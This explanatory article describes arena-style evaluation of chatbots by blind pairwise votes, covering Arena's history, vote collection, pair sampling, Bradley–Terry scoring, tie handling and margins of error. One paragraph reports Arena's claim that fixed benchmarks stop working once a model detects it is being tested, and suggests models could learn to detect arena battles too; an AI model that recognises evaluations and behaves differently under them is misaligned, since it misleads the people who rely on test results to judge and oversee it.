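# Arena-style evaluation of chatbots by blind pairwise votes

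## What arena evaluation is and why it was built

Arena evaluation ranks chatbots by popular vote. People type a request of their own, read answers from two chatbots without knowing which is which, and vote for the better answer. A statistical model then turns many thousands of votes into a ranking. The best-known example is Arena, a public website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. A company choosing between three models for its help desk could use the same procedure with its staff as voters.

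One comparison is usually called a battle. A visitor to the site types a request, such as one for a polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The site picks two models from its pool and sends both the same text. Their answers appear side by side, without names. In *How It Works*, Arena tells visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs", so they can weigh accuracy, tone and length however they like. A visitor who cannot decide can keep chatting with both models until one seems better, or can press "tie" or "both are bad". Most conversations are short. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the method, reports an average of 1.3 turns per conversation.

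After the visitor votes, the site shows the two models' names. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and the site draws a new pair after every vote, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Visitors can also pick two models by name to compare, or talk to a single one, but neither option affects the ranking.

### What fixed tests could not do

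In the spring of 2023 developers were releasing new chatbots every week, many of them small open models built on Meta's LLaMA, and it was hard to tell which were any good. The standard way to evaluate them was with fixed tests, which give every model the same questions. Most fixed tests have an answer key, so a program can mark them. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GSM-8K has school maths problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks checked by running the code.

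Many requests to a chatbot, such as one for a letter to a landlord about a boiler, have no single correct answer. A program can check that the letter mentions the boiler, but it will struggle to tell whether the letter is polite but firm. *Chatbot Arena*, the blog post that launched the site (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), says the main reason for building it was that requests can be open-ended, which makes it very difficult to write a program that grades the replies. Chiang and colleagues add that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard to establish and sometimes does not exist.

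Fixed tests have another weakness, even when they have an answer key. Developers train models on text from the web, where test questions are often published with their answers. These questions, or close copies of them, can end up in the training data even if nobody intends to cheat. This is called contamination. The model may then recall answers it could not have worked out, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. Contamination gets worse as a test ages, because the questions stay the same while people keep copying and discussing them.

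Tests also become less useful through saturation, when scores bunch near the top. Suppose three models get 96, 97 and 98 questions right out of 100. A badly worded question or a lucky guess could explain the one-question gap between each model and the next, and the test has almost no room left to measure further improvement. Chiang and colleagues list both problems, along with overfitting (tuning a model to the peculiarities of a test) and a poor match between test scores and what people want from a model. They credit DynaBench, a 2021 project on older kinds of language task, with having already identified these problems and recommended live tests with people in the loop.

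Not all of these objections apply to every fixed test. The lack of an answer key is a problem for automatic marking, but a fixed test can instead use open-ended prompts and human judges. The same group had tried something similar for Vicuna, its own chatbot, by having OpenAI's GPT-4 write the questions and compare the answers. Zheng and colleagues criticised that set-up because it offered no practical way to rate a growing number of models. Contamination is worst when questions are public, and test developers can avoid much of it by keeping the questions secret or replacing them often.

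Arena has since added an objection to fixed benchmarks that hardly anyone was making in 2023. In its October 2026 funding announcement, quoted in Chinese in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the company argued that a fixed benchmark stops working once a model detects that it is being tested. A real user's request is presumably harder to recognise as a test than a well-known exam question. However, Arena has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the alternative, and models that can detect benchmarks might also learn to detect Arena battles.

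### Fixed or live, answer key or preference

Chiang and colleagues sort evaluations into four categories by where the prompts come from and what decides the result. The prompts are either fixed or live, meaning fresh from an outside source. Either an answer key or human preference decides the result, and they count a model that imitates human judges as an approximation of human preference.

| | Answer key | Human preference, real or approximated |
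|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM-8K | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval |
| Live prompts | Weekly programming contests, annual exams | Chatbot Arena |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a passage. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval contain open-ended prompts and use GPT-4 in place of human judges. Live prompts with an answer key address the worry about contamination quite well. For example, Codeforces, a competitive programming site, holds contests whose problems have checkable solutions, and no model can have been trained on next week's problems. But these contests cannot cover open-ended tasks such as writing a letter to a landlord.

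Several companies had already gathered human preferences through live conversations, mainly to train their own models. These efforts stayed inside single organisations, and the number of people involved could be small. Chiang and colleagues compare their data with a dataset from the developer Anthropic, which holds about 339,000 conversations but involved only 143 people. Chatbot Arena had fewer conversations at the time, 243,000, but they came from about 90,000 people. Chatbot Arena was new in opening the comparison to anyone and to every developer's models at once.

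Tests in the top left box remain the most common, partly because, as Chiang and colleagues acknowledge, they are inexpensive and reproducible. Each step away from that box has a drawback. With live prompts, two models answer different requests, so one may get easier ones. With human preference as the measure, there is no outside check on whether the preferred answer was right. If a visitor asks a medical question and prefers the more confident of two answers, the vote is valid even if that answer is wrong.

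### Why voters compare two answers

The site asks people to compare two answers rather than grade each one out of ten. Chiang and colleagues chose comparison because a consistent grading standard is difficult to set across many different people. Two people may give the same answer different grades, and the same person may grade more harshly after reading a few excellent answers. Comparison avoids most of this because one person judges both answers to the same request at the same moment, so a strict voter is equally strict with both. It is also quick, which matters when the voters are unpaid.

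Comparisons give less information than grades, however. A vote for the left-hand answer records that it was better, without recording whether it was much better or whether either answer was worth having. The "both are bad" button recovers a little of the second point. By its nature, then, a ranking built from comparisons places models relative to one another, and some model will always come first, even in a weak field. In the first week the leader was Vicuna-13B, which the organisers themselves had made. (Blind voting is useful here too, since a judge who cannot see the names has no way to favour the host.)

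Comparing models in pairs is also difficult in practice because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of models. Zheng and colleagues therefore wanted a system that could work without enough data on every pair, place a new model after relatively few battles, and still produce a single ranking. In the first week, nine models made 36 pairs, so the 4,700 votes came to about 130 per pair. On 22 November 2026, the text ranking of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Those models make 90,951 pairs, so the average was only about 100 votes per pair, despite a total nearly two thousand times that of the first week.

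The ranking has to draw on indirect evidence. If model A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C, even if voters have rarely compared A and C directly. The site first used the Elo system from chess and later moved to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a single strength score and uses those scores to calculate the chance that one beats another.

An arena score rates a model's strength on the scale used for chess players. The scale has no maximum, so models cannot reach a top score as they can on a fixed test, but their scores can still be close together. In the November ranking, the top ten models were within 26 points of each other. A 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds, so the first model should beat the tenth in about 54 of every 100 decisive votes (those that favor one answer over the other).

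### From a Berkeley project to a company

Chatbot Arena opened in late April 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a research collective with roots at Berkeley. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models. It moved to its own website in September 2024 to give the project more independence, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). In April 2025 the team announced that it was turning the project into a company, and in May the company, by then called LMArena, raised $100 million. It renamed itself Arena on 28 January 2026, dropping the "LM", for language model, because it had long been ranking other things too, such as image and video generators. It makes money by selling evaluations, including to developers whose models it ranks. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October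 2026.

Published figures for Arena's size vary widely and are easy to misuse. The 9.2 million votes above are for the text ranking alone. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, put the whole platform at more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors at the end of June 2026. Much of the difference must come from the other rankings, which now number more than a dozen and cover areas such as web development, search, documents, images and video. LMArena's total was a little over 3 million votes in April 2025, and in January 2026 it counted 50 million votes since May 2025 across six such categories. Some of the 82 million may also be votes on models that visitors had chosen by name, which don't count towards any ranking.

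The press article *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) added to the confusion by putting the number of comparisons at more than 10 million on the same day that Angelopoulos put it at 82 million. The lower number is probably a mix-up with Angelopoulos's figure for monthly visitors, which was 10 million.

The precision of a text score depends on the number of text votes, so the total of 82 million, which includes votes on web pages and video clips, is the wrong count for judging it. The visitor count is even less useful. With 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, roughly one conversation in eight or nine leads to a vote. This is partly because chats with a single model don't offer a vote, but the people who vote are still a self-selected part of the audience.

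All nine models from the first week are still in the November ranking, at places between 393 and 427. Their order is the same as it was after the first 4,700 votes, except that Alpaca and OpenAssistant have swapped places. This supports the method, since a ranking made of noise would not have stayed so stable. It is not independent confirmation, though, because the current calculation may well include the old votes.

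The same list ranks Vicuna, from the spring of 2023, on one scale with Google's Gemini 4 models, from the autumn of 2026, and developers quote their places on it when they launch a product. Its reliability for these uses depends first on how hard the score is to game. Fresh prompts keep developers from memorising answers in advance, but developers can still study what voters like. Arena gives them some of its votes and conversations and lets them test unreleased models on the public under code names. Anyone can vote, including people with an interest in the result.

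It also depends on whether the score means the same thing from one month to the next. A fixed test has the same questions in December as in June. In an arena evaluation, the requests, voters and rival models keep changing, which protects the evaluation from contamination but makes scores harder to compare over time. When a model's score moves by ten points, the cause may be a change in the model or in any of these other factors.

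## Collecting blind votes on users' own prompts

Any bias in the votes also biases the results of an arena evaluation, so much of the work comes before anyone calculates a score. The organisers decide what visitors can type, which models answer, which buttons visitors can press and which votes to discard. These choices remove some biases, but most of them leave less data or introduce a smaller bias.

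### From the prompt to the vote

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts. Chiang and colleagues offered no preset ones because they wanted varied requests that resemble real use, and because people have a reason to vote if they get a free answer to their own question. The person who asked a question also tends to know what a useful answer would look like.

The drawback is that visitors can type prompts that can't separate two models. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 and found over 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters still picked a winner in 79% of these battles, compared with 72.5% in the whole dataset. Jung and colleagues suspect that these choices are arbitrary and add noise. But some voters may have preferred the friendlier greeting, and greetings make up only about 1% of the votes.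 The dataset also has 205 versions of "how many r's are in strawberry?", a question people use to catch models out. Arena removes duplicate conversations before calculating scores, though slightly reworded ones may get through.

The platform then draws the two models. If visitors chose them, famous models would get more battles, and voters would know which two names to expect. The French government's arena, compar:IA, allows both methods. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of its French-language data, 72% of the decisive votes came from random pairs and 19% from pairs that users had selected. Most of the rest came from battles that paired a large model with a small one by design. Anyone building a ranking from such data should at least check whether the user-selected pairs give different results.

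People might also favour whichever answer is on the left. Placing the models at random evens this out over many battles, and the bias seems small in ordinary battles. The left-hand answer won 49.9% of decisive votes in the French data. In the votes that Jung and colleagues studied, the left won 35.8% of all battles and the right 36.7%.

Two of the four buttons let voters pick a winner. The other two, "tie" and "both are bad", let undecided voters avoid guessing, which would add noise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.8 million battles from May 2023 to August 2024, in which 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". In the 2025 data, the two together made up 27.5%. These votes don't show which model is better, so the organisers need a rule for handling them.

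### Further turns, before and after the vote

Users can keep chatting before they vote, which can expose faults that a first answer hides, such as forgetting an instruction. But the comparison becomes less exact, because each model is continuing its own conversation. For example, "Make it shorter" is an easier request for a model whose first draft was already short.

Since May 2025, visitors have also been able to continue a conversation after voting, with two newly drawn models. According to LMArena (2025), both new models get the winning answer as context. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each gets the previous answer from its own side. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, but one session had 118 votes.

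Later votes measure something slightly different from first votes. When LMArena included them, the scores of all Google's Gemini models fell, while the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. The Gemini models did better when the previous answer came from another Gemini model. Later votes therefore partly measure how well a model continues another model's work, which is a useful skill but probably not what most readers expect the ranking to measure.

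Chats with a single model did not originally affect the ranking, but in March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of them into battles between two randomly drawn models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, votes from these battles have counted since 12 May 2026. The battles include the earlier conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer, harder and more often about coding. Visitors can skip the vote, and Arena discards the skips, so every vote it keeps is for one of the two models.

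These battles did show a bias towards the left-hand answer and towards models from the same developer as the model that had been answering before. Arena estimates both effects and removes them from the scores. An organisation that copies the idea should check for both biases, since the near-perfect balance of ordinary battles evidently does not extend to these.

### Hiding the names

The site hides the models' names until the vote because people may judge an answer more favorably if they know a famous company's model wrote it. Blinding fails if an answer reveals the model's identity, and users can easily prompt this by asking the model who made it. Chiang and colleagues therefore used a keyword search to remove conversations containing the names of models or developers, such as "Claude" or "OpenAI".

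A keyword search can discard a blind vote on an essay about OpenAI's history, and it can't stop a regular visitor from recognising a model by its usual phrasing. In January 2026 Arena rebuilt its data pipeline to apply this and other filters more consistently. The rankings changed little, although scores based on few votes could move more. This suggests that the leaked names the filter can find had not been distorting the main ranking much.

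### Which models meet

The simplest policy is to draw every pair of models equally often, but this wastes votes. If one model beats another 95 times in 100, the organisers learn very little from the next battle between them. For this reason, Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on models of similar strength, and they later proposed a formal rule for choosing pairs.

Under their active sampling rule, the chance of drawing a pair is proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the margin of error on that pair's win rate:

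$$P_t(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat{\Sigma}_{t,a,a}}{n_t(a)}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat{\Sigma}_{t,a,a}}{n_t(a)+1}}$$

Here *a* is a pair of models, *P* is the chance of drawing that pair at time *t*, *n* is its number of battles so far, and Σ̂ is the estimated variance of its results. The first square root is the current uncertainty and the second is the uncertainty after one more vote, so the difference is the expected reduction in uncertainty.

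If two pairs have equally variable results but one has had 100 battles and the other 400, an extra vote narrows the margin of error about eight times as much for the first pair. The rule therefore draws that pair about eight times as often. It also draws pairs more often when their results are more variable.

Chiang and colleagues tested the rule by simulation, using model strengths fitted to 213,576 real votes. To estimate win rates to a precision of 0.2, the rule needed 4,400 votes, 35% fewer than the 6,800 needed with random drawing. To estimate the models' scores to a precision of 0.3, it needed 16,400 votes, only 5% fewer than the 17,200 needed with random drawing.

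The small saving on scores makes sense because the rule targets the win rates of individual pairs. A model's score draws on its battles with every opponent, so the choice of the next opponent matters less. Someone who only wants a ranking can draw pairs at random and lose very little. A precision of 0.3 is also loose. It equals about 52 points on Arena's scale, or twice the spread of the top ten models in November 2026, so separating those models takes far more votes under either policy.

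Arena's current policy is closer to random drawing. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes a public model's chance of selection as "typically uniform", with adjustments to protect the ranking and the visitor's experience. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gives the example of drawing new and leading models more often. This helps a new model reach the 1,000-vote minimum for a listing, but it also gives some developers' models more battles than others.

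Unreleased models may appear in at most 80% of battles, and only against public models.

To keep unequal drawing from distorting the scores, Arena gives less weight to votes on pairs that it draws often. If it draws one pair twice as often as another, each vote on that pair counts half as much. Arena says that this keeps the scores unbiased whatever the drawing probabilities. But the weighting works only if every pair has some chance of being drawn, and a model that Arena retired in 2024 will never be paired with one released in 2026. The weighting also can't make up for a shortage of votes, so a rarely drawn model still has a wide margin of error.

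### Who votes

In about the first 240,000 votes, up to January 2024, 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. These figures are now out of date.

The log that Chen and colleagues used runs to August 2024, by which time the number of voters had grown from about 90,000 to 491,867. Voters are counted by network address, so an office may count as one voter and a person with a phone and a laptop as two. The average voter cast fewer than four votes, but on pairs of models that did not change during the period, which make up 70% of the battles, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes.

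By mid-2025 the site was more international. LMArena counted over 100 languages in its data from the new interface, and only slightly more than half of the prompts were in English.

Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. The site has surely gained more ordinary users since then, but it still attracts people who want to use a comparison site, and they may well differ from people who only want help with a practical problem.

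### What voters ask

To see what people were asking in early 2024, Chiang and colleagues turned each prompt into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning. They compressed each list to five numbers and grouped prompts that lay close together, with at least 32 prompts to a group. This produced 600 groups, the largest with only about 1% of the prompts. GPT-4-Turbo then read ten prompts from each group and named its topic.

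Chiang and colleagues took this as evidence of diversity, which is fair up to a point, but a large share of all prompts could be about programming without any single cluster being large. Basic Python, database queries and multi-threading in C each had their own cluster, with 0.2% or 0.3% of the prompts.

Later analyses suggest that this is what happened. Jung and colleagues sorted the 2025 prompts into a preset 400 clusters, then combined these into 53 broader categories and eight main subjects. Programming and AI topics made up about 30% of the prompts. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, from November 2025, reports a similar result with a different method. An AI model assigned each prompt to all the fields that fitted from a list of 23 occupational fields. About 28% of prompts fell under software and IT, 25% under writing and language, and 17% under science.

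The same post classifies 5.5% of prompts as "expert" and about a third as "hard" under an older set of criteria. An AI model assigns the expert label from the text of the prompt alone, so a prompt can get the label even if no expert wrote it. The shares also depend on which model does the labelling. When LMArena replaced its labelling model in 2025, the share of prompts labelled as "instruction following" dropped sharply, mostly because the new model was stricter.

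The mix of prompts matters because models have different strengths. In the data that Jung and colleagues studied, none of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20 by win rate, but three were in the top five for prompts about data processing and analysis. The overall ranking would have been a poor guide for a company that mostly processes data, even if every vote was sincere.

### What the sample leaves out

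Professional work is probably the biggest gap. The occupational categories describe prompts, and *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (2026) shows why they shouldn't be read as a description of the voters. Gu, Jeong and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work at Scale, which runs a rival ranking called Showdown. Its contributors get free access to leading models through an in-house chat tool, where they occasionally see an optional request to compare two answers.

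Scale has its contributors' CVs, so Gu and colleagues could match prompts to professions. Legal professionals sent under 4% of the prompts on legal topics, and health professionals sent 11% of those on health. Doctors and nurses were more likely to ask about surgery or patient records, while everyone else was more likely to ask about sleep and exercise. Of the medical prompts that health professionals sent, 61% were rated highly difficult.

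They also voted differently. A voter's profession helped predict which model they preferred, even after Gu and colleagues controlled for the topic of the prompt. Their test shows that the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it is large. For coding tasks, however, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models clearly higher than other voters did. Scale's contributors are not a random sample either, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a public ranking reflects the preferences of a particular profession.

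Another way to address self-selection is to recruit the voters. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), researchers paid 23,404 people in Britain and the United States £9 an hour, and spread the sample across 22 groups by location, age, ethnicity and politics. Readers can then see whose preferences a ranking reflects. But recruiting voters this way is expensive, and the study covers only two countries, whereas Arena's prompts come in more than 100 languages.

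Long prompts are scarce as well. The average prompt in early 2024 was 95 tokens, or roughly 70 English words. Both models must also accept the whole text, so a prompt can't exceed the smaller of their two limits. The votes from single-model chats cover longer prompts, and since March 2026 Arena has had a separate ranking for questions about uploaded PDFs. A law firm can learn little from either about how a model handles a 300-page bundle of evidence.

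Confidential material, such as a client's contract or unreleased accounts, is mostly absent from the prompts. Arena advises visitors to leave out sensitive information because it shares conversations with developers and publishes some of them after removing identifying details.

This is starting to change in Arena's Agent Mode, where visitors have been able to connect Gmail, Google Drive and other work tools since 27 October 2026, according to the site's *Product Changelog*. But Agent Mode has its own ranking, which uses signals such as retries and file downloads as well as preferences, so this does little to improve the text ranking.

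### A checklist for a small arena inside an organisation

An organisation that runs its own arena can fill several of these gaps, because it knows who its voters are and can let them use prompts from their real work. But it will have far fewer votes, so it can't count on large numbers to average out its mistakes.

- Test only the models you might actually use. Three models make three pairs, but six make 15, and each pair needs votes.
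- Put the battles inside a tool that staff already use for their work, and let them skip a vote. A separate testing site will attract the colleagues who like testing chatbots.
- Settle the confidentiality terms with every model's supplier before you start. Otherwise staff will leave out the very material you want to test.
- Give all the models the same instructions and the same access to documents. Show both answers at the same time and in the same typeface, or staff will learn to recognise the fast one.
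- Draw the pairs and the left-right positions at random. If you favour some pairs, record the probabilities so that you can correct for them later.
- Offer all four buttons. If "both are bad" wins a large share of the votes, the right choice may be none of the models.
- Search for answers in which a model names itself or its developer, and read those conversations before discarding them. In a small dataset you can't afford to lose good votes to a keyword.
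- Record the exact model version, the date, the voter's department and an anonymous voter number. Note whether the vote came first in its conversation and, if not, which model wrote the earlier answers.
- Calculate the result with and without your most active voters. If three enthusiasts in IT decide the winner, you have learned what three people in IT like.
- Compare the prompts with the organisation's real workload. If the legal team does a fifth of the work but casts a twentieth of the votes, ask it for more votes or report its results separately.
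- Fix the number of votes in advance, and don't stop early because your favourite is ahead. Forty people casting five votes a week for three weeks would give 200 votes per pair for three models. If a quarter of those are ties or "both are bad", the margin of error on each win rate will be about eight percentage points either way.

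## Turning votes into scores and reading the margin of error

Arena publishes each chatbot's score with a margin of error, such as 1507 ±5. The scores are based on a formula that uses the strengths of two chatbots to calculate the chance that one beats the other. Arena finds the strengths that best explain the votes. The ±5 allows for luck in which votes Arena collected.

### From strengths to win rates

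If chatbot A has strength $\xi_A$ and chatbot B has strength $\xi_B$, the Bradley–Terry model bases the chance that A beats B only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

Two equally strong chatbots each have a 50% chance of winning. As one chatbot's lead in strength grows, its chance approaches 100% but never reaches it. Adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the differences between them, so the scale has no natural zero, and Chiang and colleagues set one chatbot's strength to zero.

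These raw strengths are small decimals. To get numbers that look like chess ratings, Arena stretches the scale and adds 1,000, which is a cosmetic change. The stretching factor is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 173.7. With *S* for the arena score, the formula becomes:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(S_A - S_B)/400}}$$

This gives the ten-to-one odds for a 400-point lead, or a 91% chance of winning.

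The starting point is arbitrary, so a score of 1,500 means nothing on its own, and scores from separate rankings aren't comparable. In the week to 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,824 points for web development and 1,503 for text, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings. The higher web development score doesn't mean the model is better at web development than at writing.

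Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5 to one. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, and multiplying it by 173.7 gives a gap of about 70.4 points. B leads C by the same amount, so A is about 141 points ahead of C, and the formula predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, even if no one has compared the two directly. Multiplying the odds is a quicker way to get the same prediction, since 1.5 times 1.5 is 2.25 to one, or 69%.

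### Fitting all the votes at once

With hundreds of chatbots, a computer has to search for the strengths. It uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths that would have made the recorded votes most probable. For A and B alone, a 60–40 result is about 7.5 times as likely if A's true chance is 60% as it is if the true chance is 50%, and no other value does better than 60%. The full calculation does the same for every vote together:

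$$\hat{\xi} = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{q_t}\Big[H_t \log p_t + (1 - H_t)\log(1 - p_t)\Big]$$

Here *T* is the number of votes. For vote *t*, *H* is 1 if the first chatbot won and 0 if it lost, *p* is its chance of winning given the two chatbots' strengths, and *q* is the chance that the site draws that pair. Dividing by *q* gives less weight to votes on pairs the site draws often.

At the best fit, each chatbot's predicted number of wins equals its recorded number, after weighting, but the predictions for single pairs can still be wrong. If voters compare A and C directly 100 times and A wins only 55 instead of the expected 69, no three strengths can reproduce all three results: 60 for A over B, 60 for B over C and 55 for A over C. The best fit puts A 35 points above B and B 35 points above C, which predicts 55, 55 and 60. A's predicted total matches its recorded 115 wins, but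 the prediction for every pair is off by five percentage points.

Suppose the site in this example had drawn A and C 1,000 times and each of the other pairs only 100 times, with the same percentages. Weighting the votes would keep A's lead over C at 70 points. Without weights, the A–C votes would dominate and the lead would shrink to 40. The mix of pairs wouldn't affect the expected scores if the votes fitted the formula perfectly, so the weighting protects against the formula being somewhat wrong. The drawback is that a few votes on a rarely drawn pair can have a large effect on the scores.

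When every pair of models gets equal weight, ranking them by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Arena can also add terms to the exponent to account for other influences on votes, such as an answer's position on the screen, length, and formatting.

In December 2025 LMArena published Arena-Rank, the open-source code behind all its rankings. Anyone can use it in a short script to turn a file of votes into scores with margins of error, so an organisation with its own small arena has little reason to write the ranking code itself.

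### Why the site stopped using Elo updates

For its first seven months the site used the Elo system as chess federations do, changing two ratings after every game:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K \times (\text{result} - \text{predicted result})$$

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how far one game can move a rating. With *K* at 32, beating an equally rated opponent adds 16 points.

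Under this rule, the order of the battles matters. If A and B both start at 1,000, and A wins the first battle and B the second, B finishes three points ahead because A was the slight favourite when B won. If the order is reversed, A finishes ahead, although each has still won once. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) cites a demonstration in which replaying the site's own votes in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially.

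Giving recent games more weight is reasonable for chess players because their skill changes over time. Chess federations also need a rule that works game by game, without a central record of every game. When LMSYS explained its switch to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, it pointed out that neither reason applied to its site, because it had every vote on file and most chatbots don't change after release.

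LMSYS first tried adjusting *K*, but a value small enough to keep ratings steady also makes a new model's rating climb slowly. It then shuffled the votes 1,000 times, ran the Elo updates on each shuffle and pooled the results. This steadied the scores but made the margins too wide, because they included instability caused by the updating rule itself. Switching to Bradley–Terry gave almost the same ranking. It mainly improved the margins, which became clearly wider for new models with few votes.

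The switch also made it important that a name on the list always refers to the same model. A company can alter a model it hosts without telling anyone, so LMSYS began to list dated versions separately. GPT-4 from March 2023 scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies that the March version would win 57% of the time against the June one. LMSYS wasn't sure why the scores differed. Voters may have preferred the March version, but the gap could also have arisen because that version left the site before many newer rivals arrived, or because the voters had changed. LMSYS put it back online to find out, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes.

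### What to do with ties

The Bradley–Terry formula does not account for ties. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side, so *H* in the equation above becomes ½. This narrows the gaps between scores. Suppose A wins 45 of 100 votes, B wins 30, and 25 are ties. A wins 60% of the decisive votes, which gives a gap of 70 points. Splitting the ties lowers A's share to 57.5% and the gap to 53 points.

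Leaving out ties changes the scores on Arena's full list a lot at the bottom and only a little at the top. In a mid-November ranking without ties, the leading model has 1550 points instead of 1526, while an old Llama 3 model in 310th place has 1194 instead of 1277. The first eight models keep their order. The gap between first and tenth grows from 29 points to 36, which raises the expected win rate only from 54% to 55%. A published gap therefore predicts the share of votes with ties split evenly, and the stronger model's share of decisive votes is a little higher.

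Leaving out ties also removes nearly a quarter of the votes, which widens the leader's margin of error from ±10 to ±13. For a ranking, counting each tie as half a win for each chatbot is probably better. An organisation choosing a product may want to report ties separately, because a 45–30 result with 25 ties differs from a 60–40 result with none, even though the decisive votes split in the same proportion.

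The half-and-half rule also can't predict how often two chatbots will tie. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested two older statistical models that can. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, voters name a winner only if the difference they perceive exceeds some threshold. In the Davidson model of 1970, the chance of a tie depends on the geometric mean of the two chatbots' strengths. Ties become rarer in both models as the gap in strength widens, but faster under Rao–Kupper. If two equal chatbots tie 25% of the time, then at a gap of 400 points Rao–Kupper predicts ties in 9% of battles and Davidson in 16%.

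Neither model fitted the Arena data well, with errors of more than 10% on ties. Both use a single setting for how readily voters declare a tie, which applies to every pair of chatbots. Ameli and colleagues gave each chatbot its own tie settings, so a pair's tendency to tie depends on both chatbots' settings. This reduced the errors on ties about a hundredfold and improved the fit to wins and losses by a similar amount.

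I would expect some of that gain from the extra settings alone, since a more flexible model nearly always fits existing votes better.

Handling ties better doesn't necessarily change the order of the models. The easiest check is to calculate the ranking with and without ties, and to distrust any difference between models that appears in only one of the two rankings.

### How many votes a small gap needs

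A 10-point lead means a win rate of 51.44%, which is 1.44 percentage points above an even split. After *n* decisive votes between two evenly matched chatbots, the 95% margin of error on a win rate is about 0.98 divided by the square root of *n*. Reducing that margin to 1.44 percentage points takes about 4,600 decisive votes.

| Gap in points | Expected win rate | Decisive head-to-head votes needed |
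|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 116,000 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,600 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the votes needed to detect it. These numbers are also on the low side for planning. If the true gap is 10 points, the stronger model's share after 4,600 votes will fall below 51.4% about half the time, and the difference won't be statistically significant. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 9,500 votes. If a quarter of all votes are ties, collecting 4,600 decisive votes takes about 6,200 battles.

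With 150 decisive votes on a pair of models, a small arena can detect a gap of about 56 points or more. That is enough to tell a good model from a mediocre one but not to separate two leading models, so the organisation would do better to choose between those on price.

Arena has only about 100 text votes per pair of models, so it gets its precision by pooling each model's battles against all opponents. As a rule of thumb, the margin of error is 680 divided by the square root of the model's votes. This assumes well-matched opponents whose own scores are known. For a model with 4,273 votes, the rule gives ±10, the same as Arena's margin. For one with 84,375 votes, it gives a little over ±2, and Arena reports ±3.

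The rule gives a margin of about ±22 at 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires before listing a model. One model on the list, from the research institute Ai2, has only 819 votes and a margin of ±21. Its interval is 42 points wide, wider than the range of scores in the current top ten.

### What the margin covers

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. If Arena repeated its vote collection many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of similar votes would give. With more than 400 models on the list, around 20 should have intervals that don't contain that score at any time, and nobody can tell which models they are.

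Chiang and colleagues compared two ways of calculating the intervals. The bootstrap draws many new sets of votes at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores for each to see how much they vary. The sandwich estimate is a formula that remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is only an approximation. They chose the sandwich estimate because its intervals were narrower in large samples. LMArena's current code also uses a formula instead of the bootstrap, which helps it run more than 30 times as fast as the old version.

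The sandwich estimate keeps the margin of error valid, but it doesn't improve the approximation. In the example with A, B and C, more votes with the same percentages would make the intervals very narrow, but the scores would still be off by five percentage points for every pair.

The usual formula also treats each vote as independent, although a small group of very active voters casts a large share of them. A thousand votes from one person are weaker evidence of what the public prefers than a thousand votes from different people, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the published margin. No margin of this kind covers the bias from an unusual group of voters, because collecting more votes from the same group doesn't reduce it.

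### Reading a top ten

Since November 2025 Arena has given each model two kinds of rank. The raw rank is its place in the list by score, with no ties. The rank spread runs from the best place to the worst place that the intervals allow:

- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval is above this model's interval.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

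The table below gives Arena's scores for the week of 9–15 November 2026. Most of the model names come from that week's IT之家 report. The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons.

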